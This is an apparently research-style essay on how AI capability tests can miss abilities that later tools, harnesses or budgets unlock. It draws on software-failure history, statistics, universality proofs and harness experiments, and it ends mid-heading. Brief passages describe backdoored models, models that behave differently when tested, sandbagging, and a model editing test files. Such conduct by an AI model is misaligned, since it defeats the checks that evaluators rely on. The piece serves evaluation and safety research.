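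Old code caused problems on Ariane after the flight path became faster, and at Knight after a flag was given a new use. On the Therac-25, the change that mattered was the removal of a protection. Removals are probably easier to overlook than additions, because a team that lists what is new about its product will not naturally list what it has taken out.

Two of the faults also gave warning signs before anyone was harmed. Knight's e-mails arrived about an hour before the market opened, and the fuses in Chicago had been blowing ever since the centre acquired its machine. People could see both signs without simulating new conditions, but they had got used to ignoring them or treating them as a nuisance. Ariane's investigators report no comparable warning.

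Leveson (2017) concludes in *The Therac-25* that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, because safety depends on where people use it. The danger did depend on the machine, but the error was in the program on both the Therac-20 and the Therac-25, and someone who had found it on the Therac-20 could have corrected it before it hurt anyone. Similarly, a latent capability is in the weights before anyone can use it.

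### Code can be listed, but a neural network cannot

Conventional programs are easier to search than neural networks because programmers write them in separate, labelled parts. Ariane's engineers could check every number conversion in the alignment software and list seven risky variables. Knight could have searched its code for every use of the flag. A developer can also read all of a language model's weights, but nothing in the file marks which weights serve which ability. Researchers have begun to look inside models for parts that serve particular abilities, but they have nothing like a programmer's list to start from.

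Without a list of a model's abilities, some of the remedies from the accidents do not work for AI models. The Inquiry Board recommended that no software function run during flight unless the rocket needs it, and Knight had intended to delete Power Peg. A developer cannot delete every ability in a model that customers will not need. Training the model to refuse certain requests is more like adding a protective circuit than deleting the unneeded code. The test that Knight skipped in 2005 has no direct counterpart either, because it required knowing that Power Peg existed.

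A list of functions was less help in these cases than one might expect, so this contrast should not be given too much weight. Ariane's engineers had the right variable on their list but misjudged it. Knight lost track of Power Peg even though it was in the firm's own code. The error in Tyler came from the timing between two parts of the program, so a list of the parts would not have included it. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration, quoted by Leveson and Turner, wrote that the agency's Center for Devices and Radiological Health could not possibly find every way the Therac-25's software might fail.

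Conventional code is easier to fix than a model once someone has found a fault. AECL could replace the overflowing counter with a fixed value and know that error was gone. When testers discover an unexpected ability in a model, they have no line of code to correct, and further training may make the ability harder to bring out without removing it.

Simulation carries over much better because it doesn't require a list. If Ariane's supplier had fed the planned flight into the unit, the unit would have shut down in the test even if nobody knew about horizontal bias. Similarly, developers can run a language model before release with the tools, memory and computing budget that customers are likely to give it. As Knight's eighth server showed, they also have to test the same combination of model and harness that people will use.

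Simulating new conditions before release works only if somebody can describe them. Ariane's planners knew the flight path, AECL designed the hardware that lacked the protective circuits, and Knight wrote the code that reused the flag, so the relevant people could have specified the new conditions by the time of each release. The accidents are good evidence for simulating infrastructure that exists or is in development, but we can't learn from them how to find abilities that depend on infrastructure nobody has thought of.

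Simulation is also harder for a language model. Ariane had one planned flight path with small variations, and a shutdown is hard to miss. A language model's surroundings include whatever its users may ask it to do, so testers have to choose tasks as well as tools, and then recognise success. A latent capability is also easier to miss than a latent fault. On Ariane, a single number that was too large was enough to cause the failure, but a capability such as breaking into a computer network usually requires many steps to go right, so a simulation that leaves out one necessary tool may show nothing.

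The lesson from the Therac-25 still mostly applies despite this difference. Companies often put filters and permission checks around a model, and a test of the whole product measures the model and these safeguards together. If another company later runs the same model without the safeguards, it is like a hospital that replaced a Therac-20 with a Therac-25. Testers can prepare for this without a list of abilities by removing the safeguards and testing again. They can also read the records of what the safeguards blocked, much as a hospital could investigate why a Therac-20 kept blowing fuses.

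The Inquiry Board recommended assuming that software is faulty until accepted methods show that it is correct, and criticised the opposite view. A cautious AI developer could similarly assume that a model has a dangerous ability until tests show that it does not. The developer would have much more to prove than Ariane's engineers, who needed to show that one unit would work on one rocket's flight path. The developer would have to show that the ability stays out of reach in every attainable setting, including those the testers never tried.

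## Theory: what a test can and cannot rule out

If a model fails at a dangerous task in all 300 trials, testers can calculate an upper limit on its success rate. To extend that limit to tools nobody has built yet, they need assumptions that more trials cannot justify.

### What 300 failures prove

If the model's true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The testers want to rule out every value of $p$ that would make such a run unlikely, by convention less than 5%. The limit lies where the chance is exactly 5%:

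$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failures, the testers can put the success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. They would need 30,000 failures to bring the limit down to one in 10,000.

The trials have to be independent. If a developer has switched off the randomness in a model's output, 300 runs of the same prompt give no more information than one. Even if the chance of success is at most 1% per attempt, users can raise their overall chance by trying again. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each will succeed at least once with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

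The larger problem is that the limit applies only to the surroundings in the test. Without a checker, a model that gets each step of the fifty-step task right 85% of the time completes the task in 0.03% of attempts, so 300 trials will probably produce no success. With a perfect checker and one retry per step, the same model succeeds 32% of the time, more than 30 times the 1% limit that the testers correctly reported for the original surroundings.

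The testers could extend the limit to future tools by assuming, for example, that none will raise the success rate more than tenfold. But the checker in this example raised it about a thousandfold. The testers could not have predicted this from the 300 failures, because a model with no ability at all would have produced the same record.

Sampling the surroundings as well as the trials would not solve the problem either. If testers could draw 300 harnesses at random from all those people will build in the next five years, and the model failed with every one, the rule of three would put the share of working harnesses below 1%. But users don't pick harnesses at random, and once somebody finds one that works, others copy it. The rule of three limits an average across harnesses, so it doesn't limit the latent gap, which depends on the best available surroundings.

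*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) identifies a related assumption in current practice, that results on test inputs put an upper limit on the risk in use. The paper describes a model with an internal switch that is turned on by some feature of the input. If the feature is rare in tests and common in use, testers learn little about what the model does when the switch is on. If one test input in 10,000 has the feature, 300 tests have a 97% chance of missing it. The paper is mainly about models that detect tests and behave well in them, but the same arithmetic applies when the cause is harmless. For example, no test input contains output from a tool that does not exist yet.

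In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer could give a model behaviours that no feasible test can find. Because their result concerns deliberate planting, it is not evidence that the abilities a model picks up in ordinary training are equally well hidden.

### How extra steps extend a fixed network

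In theory, new surroundings can make a large difference to what a network can compute, which gives testers more reason to worry about them. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all positions in the text at once, so in one pass a transformer can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. When the model writes out an intermediate step, it reads that step back and passes it through all the layers again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that $T$ intermediate steps therefore make about $T$ consecutive operations possible.

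*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much a transformer gains as the number of steps grows with the input length $n$. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the later results, which have tightened some of these limits.

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
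| None | At most what a circuit of fixed depth can compute | Whether most symbols in a string are 1s |
| About $\log n$ | Little or nothing more | None known |
| About $n$ | Anything a Turing machine can do in about $n$ steps | Running any finite-state machine |
| About $n^2$ | Anything a Turing machine can do in about $n^2$ steps | Whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Solving systems of linear equations |

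A finite-state machine, such as a ticket machine, is a device with a limited number of internal states. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, adds an unlimited tape. A head moves along the tape, reading and writing one cell at a time according to a finite table of rules.

To prove the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine. It has nowhere to keep a tape, so for each step of the machine it writes one step of its own, recording only what changed: the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To read the current cell, it adds up the past movements to get the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and retrieves the symbol written at that step.

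The limits in the first row apply to every transformer of the kind studied, trained or not. Many researchers conjecture that some simple-sounding problems lie beyond those limits, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has proved even the weakest version of this conjecture. The limits concern what happens as inputs grow longer, so a model with many layers may still solve short cases without writing down intermediate steps.

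The positive results are less useful for this purpose because they guarantee only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a transformer may not learn to use its intermediate steps effectively, and their design needs a slightly modified architecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating such theorems to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

Testers can still use the limits to interpret failures. A model made to answer immediately will probably fail on long enough problems of certain kinds, whatever its weights are. Such failures are therefore very weak evidence about what the same model would do if it could write out intermediate steps first.

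### An unchanged model as a universal computer

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) concerns a particular model with frozen weights, Google's language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B. The model could read only a limited length of text at a time, so with randomness switched off it was equivalent to a finite-state machine. Schuurmans connected it to an external memory, a table of names and values with no limit on its size, and proved that the combination can run any program a computer can run.

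A short outside program fetches a prompt from the memory, fills in any stored values the prompt mentions, and sends it to the model. It then searches the model's reply for instructions to store or change a value, carries them out, and fetches the next prompt. Schuurmans wrote a prompt for each of the 15 states of a small universal Turing machine. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine when its tape contains a description of that machine.

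The machine has 15 states and its tape has two symbols, so there are 30 combinations of state and symbol. In one state the symbol makes no difference, which leaves 29 cases. For example, if the machine reads 0 in state A, it writes 0, moves right and enters state B. If it reads 1, it writes 1, moves right and stays in A. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29 cases, and it gave the correct reply every time.

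These 29 checks cover computations of any length because Schuurmans could list every input the simulation would ever give the model, and there were only 29. To show that no later harness could make an ability usable, testers would need a similar list of everything those harnesses might feed into the model.

### Why universality does not predict practical ability

A universal computer can in principle run any software, including software that breaks into other computers. If we counted unlimited memory and arbitrary programs as attainable surroundings, every universal model would have every computable ability as a latent capability, and the term would be useless.

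Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) show in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* that universality does little to distinguish one model from another. They took untrained networks with random weights and trained a separate encoder and decoder to translate a universal machine's symbols into inputs that a random network would handle correctly. Above a certain size, the random networks applied all 1,857 of the machine's rules. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program, rather than adding to what it can compute in principle. Ease of programming is what matters to testers, because it determines how much a user has to supply.

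In the 2023 construction, the outside program stores the tape, looks up the current cell and keeps count of the head's position. Schuurmans restricted it to operations that a finite-state machine can perform, so that it could not be universal by itself. The model only has to check whether one digit is a 1 and copy out the matching line. Whoever prepares the tape supplies the software. If the tape held a program for breaking into computers, that program would best explain any success, as would a finished solution that a harness pasted into the prompt.

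Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, accept part of this objection. They write that the outside parsing weakened the earlier result, and they remove it. In their version, the model reads from the front of a long string and adds its output to the end, so the string serves as its memory. With a single prompt, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applied all 2,027 rules of another universal system. This shows that the parsers were not essential, but the model was still following a table of rules that people had written.

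How much a tool adds also depends on its memory. In *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) study models that carry a fixed amount of internal memory from step to step. They prove that a tool with finite memory adds almost nothing in principle, because a slightly larger model could do the tool's work internally. A single unlimited tape, however, lets the same kind of model run any algorithm. Their proof covers only tools with simple rules for setting their memory. Without that restriction, they note, a tool with one bit of memory could hide any amount of computation. They also say that their results do not cover what models can learn or how well they perform in practice.

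Real systems have limited memory and make errors. A model that makes one mistake per million steps will almost never complete ten million without one. Schuurmans avoided this problem by switching off randomness. If the replies had been random, getting 29 out of 29 correct would have shown only that the error rate was below about 10%, by the same reasoning that limits a success rate after a run of failures. Schuurmans also describes the model's behaviour as brittle. Some other language models failed, and the prompts had to avoid instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", which Flan-U-PaLM did not follow reliably.

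Rounding causes errors of its own. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares the assumptions behind several universality proofs. One proof stores the whole tape in the digits of the network's internal numbers, which need more digits as the tape fills up. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) argues that transformers with a fixed number of digits are not universal by themselves, but that agents built from them are universal if they have separate modules for decisions, execution and memory. This fits with the more favourable proofs in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, which let the number of digits grow slowly with the length of the text.

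Speed is the most practical obstacle. In the 2023 construction, every step of the simulated machine takes one call to the model. At one call per second, a billion steps would take about 32 years, while an ordinary laptop performs more than a billion operations every second.

These results give testers a good reason to take new memory and longer budgets seriously, since either can remove a limit that holds for a network on its own. But they don't help estimate whether adding a memory will take a given model from 0% to 1% or to 80%, so testers need experiments for that.

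### When a test does limit later capability

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test as a substitution. It recommends that testers replace the people and models they are worried about with stand-ins that are at least as dangerous. If the stand-ins fail, the people and models they replaced should fail too. To cover the period after release, the stand-in has to be at least as capable as any later user with any later infrastructure. In the notation of the latent gap, this means $G = 0$, meaning that nobody will find surroundings in which the model does better than in the best test.

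Testers rarely carry out the harmful act, so they test the model on a similar task or an easier component of the act. For example, if the model cannot find a flaw in a program, they infer that it cannot break into a network. This inference holds only if an attacker needs the model to find the flaw. Someone who already has a file of undisclosed flaws can skip that step, so new infrastructure, such as this file, can undermine the inference even if the model's score never changes.

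The testers also need enough trials, and more of them if they try several harnesses. Suppose they try ten, and the model fails all 300 trials with each. To be 95% confident about all ten at once, they have to allow for ten chances of being unlucky, which raises the limit on the success rate from 1% to about 1.8%. The increase is modest, and they can offset it by running more trials.

A further premise is that the model does as well in the test as it would in use. To address this, Redwood Research proposes replacing a model that might be sandbagging with a version that represents its worst plausible behaviour. Testers often produce this version by fine-tuning a copy. Redwood Research considers it a messy empirical question whether fine-tuning brings out everything.

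The test also assumes that the red team, the group playing the attackers, is at least as skilled as the attackers it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, so the assumption is fairly easy to defend in this case. It would be much harder to defend if the attackers included a government.

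Finally, the red team must have infrastructure at least as good as any that later users will have. Redwood Research confines most of its analysis to what it calls stationary deployments, where the model and its environment stay fixed. The premise can hold there, but it fails when harnesses improve after release. Redwood Research says a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community, which will keep inventing better methods for as long as people use the model.

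Even a skilled red team can use only the tools that exist when it runs its tests. Two years after release, an attacker with no special talent can download a harness that thousands of programmers have improved in the meantime. Redwood Research replies that a red team can keep pace with attackers by reading the same published research. That is true while the red team is still testing, but a result from two years ago does not account for tools built since then.

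Redwood Research therefore proposes that developers treat a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeat the tests as methods improve. If a new harness has made the model dangerous, the developer can restrict access to it, but only while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies, so the original test has to cover everything that later users may build, which the developer can only forecast. Even if the weights stay secure, each round of tests is valid only until somebody builds a better harness, and the developer may not learn about that harness immediately.

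Testers can sometimes anticipate the effect of later infrastructure by using a stand-in that no real tool could surpass. In the fifty-step task, a person with an answer key catches every error. If the model still fails with this person's help, that is good evidence that it would also fail with any automatic checker that did the same job with the same number of retries, including checkers not yet designed. This inference assumes that better help never lowers the score, which is plausible for a checker but less so for a whole harness, since Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that harness rankings varied between models.

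A stand-in can also give more help than the real tool would. A person with the answer key may give away part of the solution while explaining a mistake, just as a one-bit tool can hide a whole computation. If the model then succeeds, the testers cannot tell whether a real checker would have been enough, and they may raise a false alarm. They can accept some false alarms in exchange for a limit that covers a whole class of future tools, but as with any simulation, they have to know what job the tool will do.

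## Experiments that change the software around an unchanged model

The most direct way to measure how much a harness adds is to run one model on the same tasks in two harnesses and compare the scores. Some of the clearest results from such comparisons came out of a 2026 argument over a set of puzzle games.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a collection of short games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every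 level.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 others, which it calls semi-private because the companies' servers receive them during the test. It keeps another 55 for its competition.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful human finishes level $l$ in $h_l$ actions and the model takes $a_l$, the model's score for that level is

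$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the human earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that even the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

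### What the original harness left out

When the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private games, at 0.5%. The foundation had given models a bare harness with no tools because it wanted to compare the models themselves and worried that people could raise a score by writing their own understanding of the games into a harness.

A trial had strengthened this worry. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games and then ran these harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game outside the original three, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one known as the Duke harness. In another game it scored 0% both ways. The foundation concluded that such harnesses are a poor measure of progress towards general intelligence, because their success does not carry over reliably to new games. However, the 97.1% score also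 revealed a latent capability, since the model was unchanged and the researchers had not worked on that game.

The foundation's own harness showed the model each grid as text, asked for an action, and added the reply to a running history that the model could read on later turns. But OpenAI's models do much of their work in private reasoning before the visible reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans that had led to those moves.

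The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history held at most about 42 full grids. People need about 50 actions for one late level of the game vc33, so a model could lose the beginning of a level before it reached the end.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning, so the model could read its earlier thoughts on later turns. It also replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue without losing what it has learned. The history stayed about the same length. On the public games, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. A larger budget therefore cannot explain the improvement. According to OpenAI, the model spent less time thinking before each action because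 it no longer had to work out the game from scratch.

Because the score squares the number of actions, it could have tripled if the model had finished the same levels with about 41% fewer actions. In at least one game, though, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels in OpenAI's harness, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI had an interest in this result, which came from games that anyone can study in advance. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, nevertheless accepted the main point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he would allow general settings open to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He thought it might be unfair to run different companies' models with different settings, but found this acceptable as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

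### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, the foundation made the comparison itself, using the semi-private games and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets each model select which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness adds the features a developer has designed for managing its own model's history, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs below (costs are to the nearest $100). "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

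| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

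The Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 to 81 points and cut the cost by a third to three-fifths. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 34 points higher in this harness than its best result in the Standard harness, and it cost less. That setting should leave little private reasoning to retain, so most of the improvement in the last row probably came from how the harness kept and summarised the rest of the history.

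Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. A likely reason is that a model that has lost its earlier work can partly reconstruct it by thinking harder on each turn. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once instead of averaging several runs. Chance might explain the odd result that "low" did worse than "none" in the Standard harness, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points or more in all six rows.

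Testers who tried only the Standard harness would have left a latent gap $G$ of at least 37 points, the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%. They would also have misjudged how Astra compares with people, because in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize now publishes both results because it thinks they answer different questions. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Both aims are reasonable, but only the Provider Adapter result comes close to what a customer could get from the model.

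### Infrastructure that the testers left out

OpenAI was already using retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, when GPT-5.6 Sol got its low scores. The test omitted both, for reasons that ARC Prize had explained openly. The result is therefore good evidence that omitting existing software can hide a large capability, but it does not show that anyone could have anticipated a kind of software that had yet to be invented.

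Two months earlier, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) had described tests of GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can practise attacks. GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction as the exercise grew longer, and OpenAI warned that leaving it out would understate what some models can do. This example matters more for safety than the games do, because regulators and developers use such exercises to judge whether a model is dangerous.

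Even if nobody had yet written software for compaction, testers could have simulated it by asking a person to read the history every few dozen moves and write a summary for the model. This would have been slow, but a handful of games would have been enough to reveal an effect of this size. However, the testers would have needed to suspect that memory was the problem.

Later inventions may not all bring equally large gains, partly because a model cannot have been trained with a tool that did not yet exist. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained and their long histories summarised, so the original harness removed something the models had adapted to, and OpenAI's settings restored it. The Duke harness, built by outside researchers, suggests that training with the same software is not always necessary, but it helped in only one of the foundation's two examples.

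### Scores from the public games

Other companies have reported even larger gains. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the toolkit's harness, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. The harness logs every move in a file and lets the model search the log and write its own programs.

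The two scores come from different games. Strands Agents used 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official score comes from the semi-private set. *Schema* (2026), which presents another system for these games, says the semi-private and private sets are not open to general academic use, so outsiders can normally test only on the public one. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) adds that public-set results from commercial models have no standardised verification.

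The difference between the public and semi-private sets is hard to correct for. The foundation called the public games materially easier in its April 2026 paper, but it calls them harder than the semi-private ones in its current testing policy. In the same policy, it expects a sound submission's scores on the two sets to be within 15 points of each other. If that is right, difficulty alone cannot explain a jump of 70 points. Knowledge of the games might explain it. To show that such knowledge can raise scores, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. The Strands result is worth following up with a run on the semi-private games, which would settle most of the doubt.

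The Decoder compared OpenAI's first result, 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first figure comes from the public games and the second from the semi-private ones. The fair comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol's own 13.3% on the public games, since its official 7.8% also comes from the semi-private set. We can still be fairly confident that the two settings matter, because ARC Prize found a similar improvement with Astra on games that the public had not seen.

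### A comparison planned in advance

Researchers ran these experiments because they suspected that one harness was holding a model back, so the results probably overstate the effect of a typical change of harness. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, partly avoided this problem by publishing his hypotheses and methods before he collected data. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, which may have to search the web, read files or run calculations. He tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each question.

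In the simplest harness, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and using a tool. The second harness gives the same model three roles: a planner divides the task, an actor carries out the parts, and a rater checks progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before it can use any tools, and then carries it out. The table below shows the difference between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points.

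| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, counting software errors as wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions changed the most, from 56% in ReAct to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's servers had broken some of the Claude runs, mostly in the two more elaborate harnesses. The first two columns exclude these runs, which is sensible because the fault was unrelated to the models' ability, but this could inflate the elaborate harnesses' scores if the broken runs were on harder questions than the rest. The true difference for Opus may therefore be between 14 and 28 points.

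Starace departed from his plan in two ways that affect what the 28 points mean. First, ReAct had a web browser instead of the other harnesses' search tool, and it lacked their text editor. In his statistical analysis, the two harnesses that shared a set of tools gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct, so the tools may have mattered more than the division into roles. This makes little difference to the question of latent capabilities, since both are software outside the model. Second, he switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money. A harness that makes a model write a plan may partly replace that reasoning, so the swings might shrink with reasoning on.

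He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among the Claude models, the gap did fall steadily from Haiku to Opus on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the strongest of the three had the largest gap. A tester who finds that harnesses hardly matter on easy tasks therefore can't assume the same for hard ones.

### When added software does not help

More elaborate software made some of Starace's results worse. Haiku answered 22.6% of the easier questions when it had to plan first, about 23 percentage points less than in its best harness. Opus did best on these questions in plain ReAct, although ReAct's lead mostly disappears when the broken runs are excluded.

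*Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, a November 2026 blog post (micjm, 2026), gives evidence that the strongest models need little special software for programming. It uses coding tests by Ramp, a business-software company, which ran each model in the harness (the software around the model) designed for it and in a generic one that offered only a command line. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.8% in its own harness and 71.2% in the generic one, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% and 73.0%. The largest losses from switching to the generic harness were 9.8 points each, for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

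Across 13 models, those with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to lose less. The relationship is weak. It accounts for about 30% of the variation, and its p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra had almost the same index score, yet one lost 0.8 points and the other 9.8. Even the largest loss is small compared with the gaps on ARC-AGI-3. This agrees with the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, in which the choice of harness mattered much less for newer Claude models than for an older one.

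Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, studied both gains and failures in more detail. They gave each model a very simple harness and had it repair real software in 20 practice tasks. The same model then examined its failed attempts and rewrote the harness's instructions, memory and tools. After three rounds, they tested the final harness on 50 new tasks. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. They repeated this for three models and eight programming languages.

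Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 12.9% to 87.1% on C++ tasks and from 2.9% to 82.9% on Java tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained between 15 and 31 points in every language except Python, where no model improved. GPT-5-mini made no statistically significant gain in any language.

In a separate trial, Yang and colleagues gave Haiku's harness a ready-made tool for finding duplicated code before the rewriting began. The rewriting raised the score from 11.1% to 22.2% without the tool, but the score ended at 9.3% with it. They saw in the records that the tool diverted the model's steps and attention, and that the model spent its rounds fitting the tool in instead of writing useful rules. They ran the comparison only once, and the differences for Haiku in their main experiment had standard errors of roughly 7 to 9 points, so much of the 13-point difference could be due to chance.

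They found a much clearer case of harm when they moved harnesses between languages. A harness developed for one language raised DeepSeek's score in another in 18 of 20 pairs. But when they used the JavaScript harness for TypeScript, a closely related language, the score fell by 2.3 times as much as TypeScript's own harness had raised it. That implies a score of about zero, compared with 44% in the simple harness. A TypeScript program can pass its tests and still fail a separate check of its data types. The JavaScript harness's instructions were to run the tests before submitting, and they didn't mention the type check.

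These failures confirm that extra help from a harness can lower a score, so a test that uses a single elaborate harness as a stand-in for later ones is less reliable. Testers are safer keeping the simpler harnesses when they add new ones.

### What could explain both patterns

Yang and colleagues propose that a harness helps when a model could have succeeded but spoils its own work. In many of their C++ tasks, Haiku repaired the program correctly but then edited the test files. This prevented the grading software from installing its own tests, so the correct repair scored zero. A single rule against editing test files removed most of these failures. Of the 256 tasks that models solved more often after the rewriting, 88% had originally shown a fault that the researchers' software could detect, usually an edited test file.

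This account also fits the cases without gains. In Python, the models rarely made such mistakes. GPT-5-mini seldom made them in any language, and mostly failed because it could not find the faulty code or write a correct repair, which no rule in a harness would fix. The rate of detected faults correlated strongly with the gain across all 24 combinations of model and language ($r = 0.81$). Yang and colleagues noticed the cases without gains before they had an explanation for them, so these cases do not test the account. They also acknowledge that some of the gain reflects the grading rules, because outside the benchmark an edited test file would not usually turn a correct repair into a failure. That part of the gain therefore reflects a badly matched test rather than a latent capability.

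A similar explanation works for the games, where the original harness threw away reasoning that the model had already done. It may also explain why strong programming models do well with only a command line. They can use it to save notes, run tests and write new tools, so they can build much of the missing harness themselves. Astra could only write notes in the Standard harness, but when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it built its own tools. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and for moving patrols.

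If this is right, a harness adds most when the task requires something the model cannot make for itself. It adds little when the model already has a substitute, or when the model fails for reasons that no software around it can fix. Starace's results fit this explanation less well. His ReAct harness included a command line, and Opus still did much worse in it on the harder questions. Opus may have been unable to replace the search tool, or it may have needed the planning because its reasoning was turned off, but his data cannot separate these possibilities.

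Given this explanation, testers can check the records of failed runs for more than whether each run ended normally. If many correct solutions fail at the last step, or the model abandons plans and then works them out again, a better harness would probably raise the score. A large gain is less likely if the model never comes close to a solution.

Testers could also let a model rewrite its own harness before release, as Yang and colleagues did. This needs only a few practice tasks, and no human has to think of the improvements. The rewriting does not seem to require a strong model either. On tasks in Go, DeepSeek's score rose from 18.5% to 34.2% when a small open model with 20 billion weights rewrote the harness, and to 35.6% when the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Testers could use this method to find some capabilities that depend on harnesses nobody has written yet.

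Yang and colleagues also tested the limits of such a search. They changed the test environment so that running a test failed with an error message that named the remedy. General good practice would not help, so the harness had to record that specific remedy. After the rewriting, the harness contained the usual general advice but not the remedy, and the score went from 76.1% to 71.7%, a change within the range of chance. The method found familiar kinds of improvement but missed an unfamiliar one.

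## Experiments that give an unchanged model a larger budget

Testers can also keep the harness as it is and raise the model's token budget, the amount of text (counted in word fragments, or tokens) that the model may process on one task before they stop it. In the notation $P(w,E,b)$, only $b$ changes. Users can do the same after release by paying for a longer run, so testers need to know how much capability they miss by testing with a small budget.

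### What a cap on tokens hides

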